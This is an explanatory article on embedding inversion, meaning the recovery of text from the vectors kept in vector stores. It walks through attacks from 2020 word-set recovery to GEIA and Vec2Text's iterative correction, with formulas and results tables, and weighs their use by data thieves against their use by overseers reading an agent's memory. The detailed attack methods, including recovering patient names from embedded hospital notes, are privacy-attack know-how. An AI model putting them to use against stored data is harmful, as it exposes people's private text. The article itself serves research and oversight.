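# Reconstructing text from dense embeddings in vector stores

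## What does a vector store keep, and what would it mean to read it?

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, that represents a passage of text. Software compares embeddings to find passages about the same thing, even when they share no words. Search engines and many AI agents work this way. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, keeping notes as they go. To find a note from last month, an agent turns its question into an embedding and looks for the stored note with the closest embedding. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) names agent systems among the applications that place new demands on embedding models.

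A person learns nothing from looking at the numbers in an embedding. This is a problem for an overseer, a person or system responsible for checking what an agent does and stores, if the agent's memory consists of embeddings. Embedding inversion is the attempt to recover a passage from its numbers alone. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of short passages word for word in their most favourable setting. Whether such results would help an overseer depends on what the store holds and what counts as reading it.

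### One note, from text to numbers and back

Suppose an agent that keeps the books for a small firm writes itself this note:

> Marta approved the payment of 900 euros to our printer in Lisbon before Friday's board meeting

The software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Payment" may stay whole, while "Friday's" may become two or three pieces. The tokens then go into an encoder, the model that turns a passage into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's encoder, in which a transformer (the network design behind current language models) produces one vector per token. Each vector depends on the surrounding tokens as well as its own. The encoder averages these vectors into one, and a last step brings the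 result to 3,072 numbers, whether the input is a one-line note or a page of prose.

Instead of averaging, the Qwen3 encoders add an end marker to the text and take the vector at that position, which has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the model. With either method, no particular stretch of numbers in the output corresponds to "Marta".

The agent's software now saves the embedding in a vector store, a database that holds embeddings and returns those closest to a query's embedding. *Points*, part of the documentation for the vector store Qdrant, describes a record as an identifier, a vector and an optional "payload". The sample vector in Qdrant's *Vectors* begins −0.0131, 0.0204, −0.0079, −0.1111. Qdrant stores each number in 32 bits by default, so an embedding of 1,536 numbers takes up 6 kilobytes, while the note about Marta takes up less than a tenth of a kilobyte as plain text.

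According to Qdrant's *Payload*, the payload stored with an embedding can hold any information that fits JSON, a common format for structured data. Upstash's *Metadata and Data* describes a field in another store that suits raw text. If the record includes the original text, reading the memory means opening the record. Otherwise, the text may be in another database or not be stored at all. Morris and colleagues describe hosted services to which a customer sends only embeddings. The service answers a search with the index of the matching document, and the customer looks up the document on its own machines.

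Some weeks later the agent needs to know who signed off on the Lisbon printing bill. The same encoder turns that question into a vector, and the store looks for the nearest notes, most often by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. As *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) explains, the result ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. In a toy encoder with two numbers per passage, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and the note about Marta at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A note about holiday dates at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0 against the same question. The store returns the record about Marta, and the agent gets the wording the language model needs from the text payload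 or from wherever the identifier points.

### What training rewards

Encoders learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training pulls the two embeddings of a pair together and pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts apart. In its simplest form, for a batch of $B$ pairs with question embeddings $q_i$ and passage embeddings $p_i$, training lowers this quantity:

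$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\cos(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\cos(q_i,p_j)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is near 1 when a question is much closer to its own passage than to the others, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect it. The unrelated texts are the other $B-1$ passages in the batch, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, so developers don't need to collect them separately. Many developers also add "hard negatives", passages that resemble a right answer but aren't one.

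The formula uses only similarities between vectors. Rotating the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged, so no single number in an embedding has a meaning of its own. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* notes that only semantic similarity constrains which vector a text receives, and that the numbers vary with the random values that training starts from.

Embeddings can keep some of a text's wording as well as its meaning, because the formula contains no reward for dropping anything. Registering names and amounts helps an encoder tell the note about Marta from hundreds of others, some about payments and some about Lisbon. Roughly speaking, training favours whatever a question and its passage have in common, and people often ask about names but seldom about commas. A comma may still leave a trace in the vector, since nothing in training works to remove it. *How Much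 Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that organisations that store vectors in place of text often implicitly assume that the wording is lost.

An embedding has enough room to hold the full text of a short passage. The Gradient considers passages of 32 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers at 32 bits each, which makes 24,576 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, any such passage takes about 480 bits, so the vector has about fifty times the space it would need. But the vector may not keep all of the text, because each layer of a neural network can only preserve or lose information about its input, and some layers surely lose some. If two different passages ended up with the same vector, no method could tell from the vector which one the agent had written. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the wording survives.

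### Inversion as a search

Write $f$ for the encoder, $x$ for the original text and $e=f(x)$ for its embedding. The reader has $e$ and wants $x$. Morris and colleagues state the task as a search for the text whose embedding points most nearly the same way:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x'}\,\cos\big(f(x'),\,e\big)$$

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{144}$ passages of 32 tokens, too many to try them all, so practical methods learn to guess. One can train a model on many texts and their embeddings until it can produce a plausible text for a new vector. One can also test a guess by re-embedding it (running it through the encoder) and comparing the result with the target vector. Re-embedding requires black-box access, which is the ability to submit text to the encoder and see its output, with or without access to its weights (the internal numbers that training sets).

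If the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the reader can take the guess as correct, provided that different texts almost never share a vector. Morris and colleagues state this assumption and found no evidence against it in their experiments. A guess that scores just below 1 can still get facts wrong. In one of their examples, the original text says a German painter was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. A draft that gave the date as 18 August and the place as "Egeland" had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

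### Scoring a reconstruction

Three measures recur in the research. Exact match is the share of passages that a method reconstructs word for word, though studies differ in how strictly they define a match. Elaasar and Lopes, for instance, ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces. BLEU scores overlap in word sequences, usually one to four words long, from 0 to 100. Token F1, also scored from 0 to 100, measures overlap in tokens regardless of their order. It balances the share of guessed tokens that occur in the original against the share of original tokens that occur in the guess.

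Here are two invented reconstructions of the note about Marta, scored with each word as one token and without regard to capitals or punctuation.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria approved the payment of 900 euros to our printer in Lisbon before Friday's board meeting | No | 93 | 94 |
| Before Friday's board meeting, Marta signed off on paying the Lisbon printer 900 euros | No | 21 | 67 |

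The top line gets 15 of 16 words right, along with 14 of 15 word pairs, 13 of 14 triples and 12 of 13 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.93, or a score of 93. But the line gives the wrong name for the person who approved the payment. The paraphrase below it gets every fact right and scores only 21.

The same thing happens with real data. The method of Morris and colleagues reconstructed a doctor's note about a patient called Rhona Arntson from its embedding, and produced "Rhona Arpson" in a sentence that was otherwise close to the original. More recent measures don't solve this problem. Elaasar and Lopes also use BERTScore, which compares tokens by their meaning in context, and every group of ordinary prose in their tests scores above 87 out of 100. They note that these scores don't directly measure the recovery of names, numbers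 or sensitive details, which they did not measure separately.

The least demanding way to read a stored vector is to identify the topic of its text, such as a payment to a supplier. This is often possible without inversion. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* shows how to classify a text by embedding the name of each category and picking the one closest to the text's own embedding. An overseer with access to the encoder could do this with any stored vector. A poor BLEU score for reconstructed text is therefore weak evidence that sensitive information is safe. Morris and colleagues caution that embeddings may still reveal a patient's area of treatment even when reconstruction of the text fails.

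Recovering particular facts is more demanding. An auditor would look for details such as Marta, 900 euros and Lisbon, and the natural measure is the share of names or amounts recovered correctly. Recovering the full wording is the most demanding, and its measure is exact match. The full wording is sometimes necessary, because "Marta approved" and "Marta said she would approve" share a topic and all their names but differ in meaning, and a password or account number is useless if one character is wrong.

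### Thieves and overseers

Nearly all the research on inversion treats the reader as a data thief. Elaasar and Lopes assume an adversary who has some vectors, perhaps from compromised storage, knows which encoder made them and can send it any text. The Gradient gives the examples of a hacker in the database and a provider that would like to sell its customers' data to advertisers. Research on defences makes the same assumption. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) concerns protecting stored documents from an adversary who has both the embeddings and the model. Exceptions include an earlier decoder, mentioned by Morris and colleagues, that turned embeddings back into search queries to make training data for a search system, and *ctELM* (2026), which is about decoding and manipulating embeddings of clinical trials. The focus on theft also shapes which problems researchers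 consider hard. Raelijohn and colleagues sort the published attacks by what the thief must already have, and find that each one needs either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

A company overseeing its own agent may own the encoder, the vector store and the logs of what the agent wrote. It then knows which encoder made the vectors, can re-embed as many guesses as it likes, and can train an inversion model on the agent's own notes, whereas a thief might have only web pages to train on. With the logs, it can also check the store without inversion, by embedding the logged text and comparing the results with the stored vectors. Other overseers have less access. An outside auditor might receive little more than a copy of the store, and a company that rents its encoder from a commercial provider has black-box access at best.

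The thief and the overseer also differ in how much error they can tolerate. Someone who steals a million vectors does well if one in ten yields a readable message, even if a few names are wrong. An overseer usually wants to know about one record, possibly an unusual one, and will act on the answer. If the reconstruction wrongly names "Maria", the wrong employee has to explain a payment of 900 euros. Reconstruction with an average score of 90 can therefore seriously breach privacy and still be too unreliable to justify an accusation.

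## How much did the first attacks recover?

The first attacks on sentence encoders, published in 2020, recovered the words of a text but not their order. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, worked with single sentences and left recovering exact sequences as an open problem. An attack that wrote out whole sentences followed in 2023.

### Words without their order

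Song and Raghunathan took 100,000 sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of 14,000 books, and tried to recover each sentence's words from its embedding. They used four encoders. They trained two themselves, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text word by word) and a small three-layer transformer. The other two were BERT and ALBERT, widely used language models with 12 layers each. For these, they averaged each sentence's token vectors into one embedding.

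Their first attack requires the encoder's weights. It searches for words whose embedding lands as close as possible to the target $e$. The usual way to run such a search is to improve a guess in many small steps, but there is nothing halfway between "printer" and "payment". So the attack fills each position in the sentence with a blend of the vectors for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts the blends:

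$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_\ell}\big\|f(\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_\ell)-e\big\|^2,\qquad \hat v_i=V^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)$$

Here $V$ holds the encoder's vector for each word, and $z_i$ holds one adjustable number per word for position $i$. The softmax function turns those numbers into shares that add up to 1, and a small $T$ (0.05 in the experiments) pushes each blend towards a single word. The final guess for each position is the word with the largest share.

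This worked moderately well on the LSTM and hardly at all on BERT. Song and Raghunathan suspect that the upper layers of a deep network are more abstract, so the search ends at synonyms and related words. Their remedy was to train a simple linear map $M$ from the final embedding back to the average of the word vectors that went into the encoder. The attack then looks for a few words that add up to that average:

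$$\min_{z\ge 0}\big\|V^{\top}z-M(e)\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The vector $z$ now has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The second term keeps most entries at zero, because a sentence contains only a few of those words.

The second attack needs only black-box access. The attacker embeds many other texts and trains a network to predict a text's words from its embedding. In the simpler version, multi-label classification, the network classifies each word in the vocabulary separately as present or absent. In the other, multi-set prediction, it predicts one word at a time based partly on the words it has already predicted, so "board" can make "meeting" more likely. The table gives F1 scores for the predicted sets of words. Attacks that needed training used 200,000 other BookCorpus sentences.

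| Encoder | Direct search (weights) | Search through word average (weights) | Multi-label classification (black-box) | Multi-set prediction (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57 | 60 | 55 | 63 |
| Small transformer | 36 | 63 | 39 | 55 |
| BERT | 1 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| ALBERT | 3 | 62 | 65 | 74 |

Multi-set prediction did best on three of the four encoders, so an overseer who rents an encoder would have lost little by not seeing its weights. Training multi-set prediction on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead of BookCorpus ones lowered its score by two to five points, so the training texts didn't have to match the target texts closely.

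Song and Raghunathan separately tested whether embeddings reveal who wrote a text. They embedded 10 to 50 labelled sentences by each of 100 to 800 authors, then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to attribute other sentences by the same authors. They counted an attribution as correct if the right author was among the classifier's top five guesses. With the two encoders they had trained themselves, the classifier did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. Those encoders had learned to give neighbouring sentences similar embeddings. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, but they also tend to share characters and settings, so some of the accuracy may come from subject matter rather than style.

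Pan and colleagues, also in 2020, aimed at narrower targets. Li, Xu and Song (2023) write in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that this earlier work used labelled outside data to recover keywords and fixed patterns. Song and Raghunathan note that an attacker can recover a larger share of the text by assuming it has some structure. Such an attack would suit an auditor who already knows what to look for, such as one supplier's name.

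For anyone without such a list, an F1 score of 60 or 70 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose an attack on the note about Marta and the Lisbon printer returned the set {the, of, to, our, in, before, payment, meeting}. All eight words are among the sixteen in the note, so F1 is 67. The paraphrase that got every fact right had the same score, yet this set contains no name, amount or place.

When Li and colleagues ran both black-box attacks on newer encoders, most of the recovered words were stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Neither attack recovered more than 3% of named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like) on their two main datasets. The attacks also don't recover word order, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the set {Alice, likes, Bob} fits "Bob likes Alice" as well as "Alice likes Bob".

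### Writing the sentence out

Li and colleagues instead proposed the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), which trains a language model to write the sentence. A model like OpenAI's GPT-2 normally turns each token into a vector and predicts the next token from the vectors so far. GEIA puts the sentence embedding where the first token's vector would normally go. If the embedding is the wrong size, one extra trained layer resizes it. The attacker doesn't change the encoder and needs only black-box access to it.

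For a sentence with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_u$ and an end marker $w_{u+1}$, training lowers this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{u+1}\log \Pr\big(w_i \mid f(x),\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\big)$$

For the note about Marta, the decoder first predicts "Marta" from the embedding alone, then "approved" from the embedding and "Marta", and so on. If it gave the correct token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 1%, the token adds 4.6. During training, the decoder always receives the true earlier tokens. With an unknown vector, it has only its own earlier output to continue from, and Li and colleagues used beam search, keeping the five most probable partial sentences at each step.

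The attack took little compute. Li and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights from scratch in about seven hours on two consumer graphics cards. They tested the attack on five encoders with two datasets. PersonaChat contains casual conversation, with sentences averaging about 12 words. QNLI contains questions and answers based on Wikipedia, with sentences averaging 18 words and far more distinct names.

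| GEIA, range over five encoders | PersonaChat | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 53–63 | 34–37 |
| Named entities recovered | 28–56% | 15–18% |
| Exact match, ignoring punctuation | 13–19% | under 1% |

So by May 2023 an attacker could recover roughly one in six lines of small talk word for word, but almost no sentences from Wikipedia. Further tests on one of the encoders, SimCSE-BERT, also found that recovery varied widely with the text. On MultiWOZ, a set of task-oriented dialogues, token F1 reached 82 and GEIA recovered 61% of named entities. On a sentiment dataset with only 67,349 training sentences, F1 was 18 and the decoder often repeated stop words. An agent's routine notes may well be closer to the task dialogues than to Wikipedia, which would make them easier to recover than the QNLI sentences.

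*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments. Its token scores for GEIA were mostly within one or two points of the originals, but the older attacks did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On PersonaChat, multi-set prediction scored between 50 and 57, compared with 36 to 41 in the original paper, and on QNLI it beat GEIA by about two points on average. GEIA's advantage was more in recovering names than in overall token scores. It recovered 12 to 17% of named entities on QNLI, while multi-set prediction recovered no more than 3% on either dataset.

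Researchers still use both kinds of attack to test defenses. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) evaluates protected embeddings against GEIA and multi-label classification, among other attacks.

### A harsher retest

Later in 2023, Morris and colleagues tried both older approaches on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an encoder designed for search. They also trained their own single-guess decoder, based on the T5 model.

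| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Cosine similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (Song and Raghunathan) | 0.3 | 51 | 0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 decoder (Li and colleagues) | 1.0 | 47 | 0% | 0.76 |
| T5 decoder, one guess | 31.9 | 67 | 0% | 0.91 |
| T5 decoder, best of several guesses | 34.5 | 67 | 1% | 0.92 |

Much of the drop to scores of 0.3 and 1.0 comes from the test, because a method that returns words in no order is bound to get a BLEU score close to zero. Its token F1 of 51 is only a little below the 55 to 74 that multi-set prediction scored in 2020 on single sentences from books.

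GEIA scored lower on Wikipedia passages than on PersonaChat, where Li and colleagues had reported BLEU scores of 16 to 23. PersonaChat's sentences are less than half as long and cover a narrow range of subjects. Each extra token is another chance to spoil an exact match, and Wikipedia contains many names and dates that the decoder has seldom seen. GEIA's exact-match rate on QNLI was already below 1% in Li and colleagues' own tests, so a rate of zero on longer Wikipedia passages is unsurprising.

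A single guess can score higher than 1.0 BLEU. The T5 decoder scored 31.9 with one guess, though it didn't get any passage exactly right. Morris and colleagues trained that decoder on 5 million passages, compared with about 200,000 sentences for GEIA's original QNLI decoder. They also expanded the embedding into 16 input vectors, while GEIA uses one. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these choices from the difference between T5 and GPT-2, so it is a poor guide to how much of GEIA's low score is due to its basic design.

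### Right subject, wrong details

Li and colleagues doubted that exact inversion was possible, since an encoder that averages its token vectors can in principle give two texts the same embedding. For short passages, this was not the main obstacle. Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues built on top of their T5 decoder, checks and corrects its drafts, and it reached its 92% exact matches on the same encoder and the same kind of passage. The vectors therefore contained details that the single-guess decoder had failed to recover.

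Li and colleagues give examples of the errors GEIA made with beam search on embeddings from five encoders. From "I love playing the cello! It relaxes me!", it produced a sentence about a cello for two encoders, a violin for two and a clarinet for one. From a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, it produced a question about Fresno for only one encoder. The other four reconstructions named Tucson (twice), Mexico City and Florida. All five got the year right.

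A decoder can easily confuse a cello with a violin because swapping one for the other moves a sentence's embedding only slightly, and the decoder must have learned what that shift means. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) points out that even very similar sentences can consist of different tokens. The decoder can do well in training without learning to distinguish them. In "What was the population of Fresno in 2010?", knowing the subject and English grammar is enough to predict nearly every word except "Fresno". If the decoder can't determine from the vector which of several cities is correct, it will tend to choose whichever was most common in similar training sentences.

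Morris and colleagues tested their T5 decoder on hospital notes in which invented patient names replaced the real ones. With a single guess, it recovered 40% of first names and 28% of last names, but the full name in only 11% of notes.

A single-guess decoder also can't detect its mistakes, because it never re-embeds the finished sentence to compare it with the target. It writes from left to right, so once it has written "violin", it makes the rest of the sentence fit. Generating several guesses and keeping the one whose embedding is closest to the target raised exact matches only from 0% to 1%, as the table shows. Choosing among the guesses can't help if none of them has both the right date and the right town.

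The fluency of these reconstructions can mislead an overseer. A list of disconnected stop words is plainly incomplete, but "I love playing the violin! It relaxes me!" reads as if a person wrote it, with no sign that "violin" is a guess. A reconstructed note about a payment could name the wrong supplier and look just as convincing.

A reconstructed name may come from the encoder's training data. Tragoudaras and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences that their encoders had seen in training, replaced the names with placeholders and embedded the result. They then compared the probabilities that a GEIA decoder, trained only on PersonaChat, assigned to the original names and to plausible substitutes. The two were about equally probable without the embedding, but the originals were clearly more probable with it, although they were no longer in the text. Some masked sentences still contained clues,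 such as a full date of birth, that an encoder could have linked to a famous person. A private individual would be less exposed to that effect, but an overseer who finds a well-known name in a reconstruction can't assume that the agent wrote it.

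## How does iterative correction recover a passage from its vector?

Vec2Text, the method behind the 92% exact matches, makes an initial guess at the text and then revises it for up to 50 rounds. In each round, it re-embeds its draft, compares the result with the target vector, and has a second model rewrite the draft.

Jack Morris, the method's lead author, writes in The Gradient that the idea came from re-embedding the output of the team's single-guess decoder. The new vector was close to the target but not identical, which meant that the encoder still distinguished the two texts. The team could therefore train a model to close the gap.

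### Draft, compare, rewrite

Vec2Text uses two language models. The base model, the single-guess T5 decoder described earlier, generates a first draft $x^{(0)}$ from the target embedding $e$. The encoder then embeds this draft as $\hat e^{(0)}=f(x^{(0)})$.

The other model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the draft's embedding, the difference between them, and the text of the draft. It uses these to write a complete new draft, $x^{(1)}$. The encoder then embeds the new draft, and the corrector revises it in the same way.

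In the toy encoder with two numbers per passage, the note about Marta was at (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the first draft says that Maria approved 800 euros, and its vector is (0.28, 0.96). Its cosine similarity to the target is 0.168 + 0.768 = 0.936, and subtracting its vector from the target gives a difference of (0.32, −0.16). A real difference has hundreds of numbers. The corrector was trained on millions of such differences, each paired with a faulty draft and the correct text, and it learned which changes of wording tend to go with which shifts in the vector.

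Morris and colleagues relate iterative correction to controlled generation, which means making a language model write text that meets a measurable condition. Most methods for that task calculate how small changes in their internal values would affect the score, which requires access to the internals of the scoring model. Song and Raghunathan's direct search had the same requirement. Vec2Text needs only black-box access because it just submits texts to the encoder and reads the vectors that come back. The Gradient calls the process "learned optimization" because the corrector learns from examples which way to adjust the text.

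Formally, the probability of a particular text after one more correction is

$$p(x^{(t+1)}\mid e)=\sum_{x^{(t)}}p(x^{(t)}\mid e)\;p\big(x^{(t+1)}\mid e,\,x^{(t)},\,\hat e^{(t)}\big),\qquad \hat e^{(t)}=f(x^{(t)})$$

The sum runs over every draft the previous round could have produced. Suppose there are only two. The base model names Maria with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 it names Marta but gets the amount wrong. If the corrector turns the first draft into the true note 50% of the time and the second 80% of the time, the probability of the true note after one correction is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59.

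The recursion has to start somewhere, and its starting point is a correction of nothing:

$$p(x^{(0)}\mid e)=p\big(x^{(0)}\mid e,\,\varnothing,\,f(\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an empty text. In practice the base model supplies the first draft. There are too many possible drafts to compute the full sum, so Vec2Text keeps only one or a few from each round to the next.

### Getting a vector into a language model

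T5 reads a sequence of token vectors, while an embedding is a single vector that may not even have the right size. Vec2Text converts it with a small network:

$$\mathrm{EmbToSeq}(e)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e)$$

GTR-base embeddings have 768 numbers. The matrix $W_1$ turns these into another 768 numbers, and $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The matrix $W_2$ expands the result to 12,288 numbers, which the software splits into 16 vectors of 768. T5 processes these as it would the vectors of 16 ordinary tokens, so Elaasar and Lopes call them pseudo-tokens. Morris and colleagues chose 16 because their preliminary experiments showed diminishing returns beyond that.

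The corrector has three such networks, each with its own weights, for the target embedding, the draft's embedding and the difference between them. Each network produces 16 vectors, and the draft's token vectors come after these. For a draft of 32 tokens, the input is 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 positions long. The difference is redundant because it can be computed from the two embeddings, but supplying it means the corrector doesn't have to learn the subtraction.

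### Training on the base model's mistakes

Morris and colleagues trained the GTR corrector on the same 5 million Wikipedia passages as the base model. Their published code, *vec2text*, divides the training into three steps. The developer trains the base model to write texts from embeddings, runs it over the training passages to collect a draft of each, and then trains the corrector on those drafts. The corrector takes the target embedding, the draft and the draft's embedding as input and learns to write the original passage, using the same kind of next-token loss as GEIA.

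This way the corrector trains on errors that a real decoder makes, such as a plausible but wrong town, rather than invented ones. It trains on only a single correction, from the base model's draft straight to the original, so it is a little surprising that it can improve its own output dozens of times in a row. Morris and colleagues point to the spread of the training drafts, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 to their targets. Some were much closer and others much further away, so a draft from a late round still resembles something in the training data.

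Both models start from T5-base and have about 235 million weights each, which is very small for a language model. Morris and colleagues trained their slowest model in about two days on four workstation graphics cards. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the full procedure would take ten days on a single H100, a data-centre processor, so they made half as many passes through the data. With five graphics cards, Elaasar and Lopes trained a base model for GTR in 4 hours and its corrector in 28. For one of OpenAI's encoders, the stored drafts took up 192 gigabytes.

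If the encoder is a paid service, anyone trying to recover the text must also pay to embed the training texts. Morris and colleagues put this cost at $35 for 5 million documents of 70 tokens each, at 2023 prices. A company that wanted to read its own agents' vectors could easily afford the total cost.

### One passage in four rounds

Morris and colleagues demonstrate the method on a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter born in Ebingen. The base model produced the draft in round 1, and the corrector produced the other three.

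| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first draft gets the man's name, the month and the country right. It calls him an artist without saying what kind, and gets his birth year and town wrong. Round 2 corrects the year and the occupation, round 3 corrects the day and the town, and round 4 restores a comma after "August".

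Dates and places probably come late because they hardly change the embedding, which is also why GEIA got them wrong. While the draft has the wrong occupation and decade, those errors account for most of the difference vector. Once the corrector has fixed them, the day and the town account for most of what remains. Commas and brackets affect the embedding even less. In a separate analysis of scientific papers, Morris and colleagues found that their model generally did better on common words than on rare ones, but often got brackets and dashes wrong even though they were among the most frequent characters in its training data.

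Most of the increase in similarity comes between rounds 1 and 2. After that, the draft with the wrong birthday and birthplace has the same rounded score as the one missing only a comma.

### Following several drafts at once

In its simplest form, Vec2Text is greedy. The corrector picks the most probable token at each position and produces only one draft per round. A greedy run gets stuck easily because the corrector always gives the same output for the same input. If it ever returns the draft it was given, every later round will return that draft too.

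Sequence-level beam search keeps $b$ drafts. In every round, the corrector rewrites each draft in $b$ different ways, the encoder embeds all $b\times b$ rewrites, and the search keeps the $b$ distinct texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. It accepts a new text only if its embedding is closer to the target than what the previous round found. With $b=8$, the widest beam that Morris and colleagues tried, the corrector produces 64 rewrites per round.

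GEIA's beam search ranked partial sentences by probability, which favours the more common town. Vec2Text ranks finished drafts by how close their embeddings are to the target, so it can select an improbable town if that name brings the embedding closer.

The documentation of *vec2text* compares the settings on two sentences embedded with OpenAI's ada-002 encoder. The first sentence says where Jack Morris studies. The initial guess omitted his first name and changed Cornell Tech to Cornell University. Twenty greedy rounds restored "Jack" but made him a student "in tech" at the university. Twenty rounds with a beam of four recovered the sentence exactly. The second sentence is the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Greedy correction produced the phrase "age of betrayal", which isn't in Dickens. The beam of four recovered this sentence exactly too, though the passage was very likely in the T5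 model's training data.

A wider beam requires more computation per passage. Fifty rounds with a beam of eight can take 3,200 calls to the encoder, or about 100,000 tokens for a 32-token passage. OpenAI's product page for *text-embedding-ada-002*, which the company now lists as an older model, gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens, so those calls would cost about one cent. Zhuang and colleagues evaluated 1,000 passages with these settings in around four hours on one H100, or about 14 seconds per passage. That is fast enough to investigate a few hundred suspicious records, but one H100 would need more than four years to process a store of ten million vectors.

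### How many passages come back intact

Morris and colleagues tested three versions, each on passages from the same collection as its training texts. The version for GTR used Wikipedia. The two versions for ada-002 used MS MARCO, a collection of short passages from the web. One was trained on texts of up to 32 tokens and the other on texts of up to 128.

| | GTR, 32 tokens: BLEU | GTR, 32 tokens: exact | ada-002, 32 tokens: BLEU | ada-002, 32 tokens: exact | ada-002, about 81 tokens: BLEU | ada-002, about 81 tokens: exact |
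|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 0% | 26.2 | 0% | 17.0 | 0.6% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% | 44.1 | 5.2% | 29.9 | 1.4% |
| 20 corrections, greedy | 83.9 | 40.2% | 61.9 | 15.0% | 43.1 | 3.2% |
| 50 corrections, greedy | 85.4 | 40.6% | 62.3 | 14.8% | 44.4 | 3.4% |
| 50 corrections, beam search | 97.3 | 92.0% | 83.4 | 60.9% | 55.0 | 8.0% |

Most of the improvement from greedy correction comes in the early rounds. Going from 20 rounds to 50 adds less than half a percentage point for GTR, which would be consistent with most runs having finished or got stuck by then. Beam search then more than doubles the number of exact matches. Greedy GTR reconstructions already had a token F1 of 97, so a typical failure had perhaps one wrong token out of 32.

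The ada-002 results are lower even though its embeddings have 1,536 numbers, twice as many as GTR's. Both the encoder and the choice of texts changed, so it's unclear which is responsible. Length also matters. If errors are independent, an exact-match rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens means that about 98.5% of tokens are right. At that rate, 28% of the 81-token passages should have been recovered exactly, but only 8% were. So longer passages have a higher error rate per token, as well as more tokens to get wrong. Even so, token F1 for the longer passages was 84, enough to follow what most of them are about.

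Two later efforts have replicated the 92.0% result, with slightly higher scores. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reports 94.0% using the weights that Morris and colleagues released. *nanoV2T*, a small teaching version of the method by the programmer Hannibal046, reached 93.2%.

Zhuang and colleagues found two faults in the original experiment. First, 50.7% of the validation passages also appeared in the training data, so the model might have recalled them from memory. After they removed the duplicates, the released model still recovered 92.2% of passages exactly, compared with 94.4% on the original set. Second, the code left out GTR's final layer, so Morris and colleagues had inverted vectors that a search system using GTR properly would never store. When Zhuang and colleagues retrained the method on the correct vectors, it recovered 94.0% of passages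 exactly on the original set and 90.1% without the duplicates.

The result depends more on the encoder than on either of these faults. Zhuang and colleagues trained Vec2Text against several others, again with Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens:

| Encoder | How it forms one vector | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, corrected | average of token vectors | 90.1% |
| SimLM, before training for search | vector of a special first token | 64.4% |
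| DPR variant | average of token vectors | 57.9% |
| BERT, no training for search | average of token vectors | 51.6% |
| DPR variant | vector of a special first token | 50.0% |
| BERT, no training for search | vector of a special first token | 11.7% |

Zhuang and colleagues suspect that averaging makes inversion easier because it explicitly gathers information from every token. The two BERT results support this, though they also differ in the similarity measure. The eight-point gap between the DPR variants may be partly chance, since Zhuang and colleagues report 43.0% for their basic DPR encoder in one table and 54.6% in another. SimLM shows that averaging isn't necessary. Its developers trained it by having a weak decoder fill in missing text with help from the first token's vector, which is close to training an encoder for inversion.

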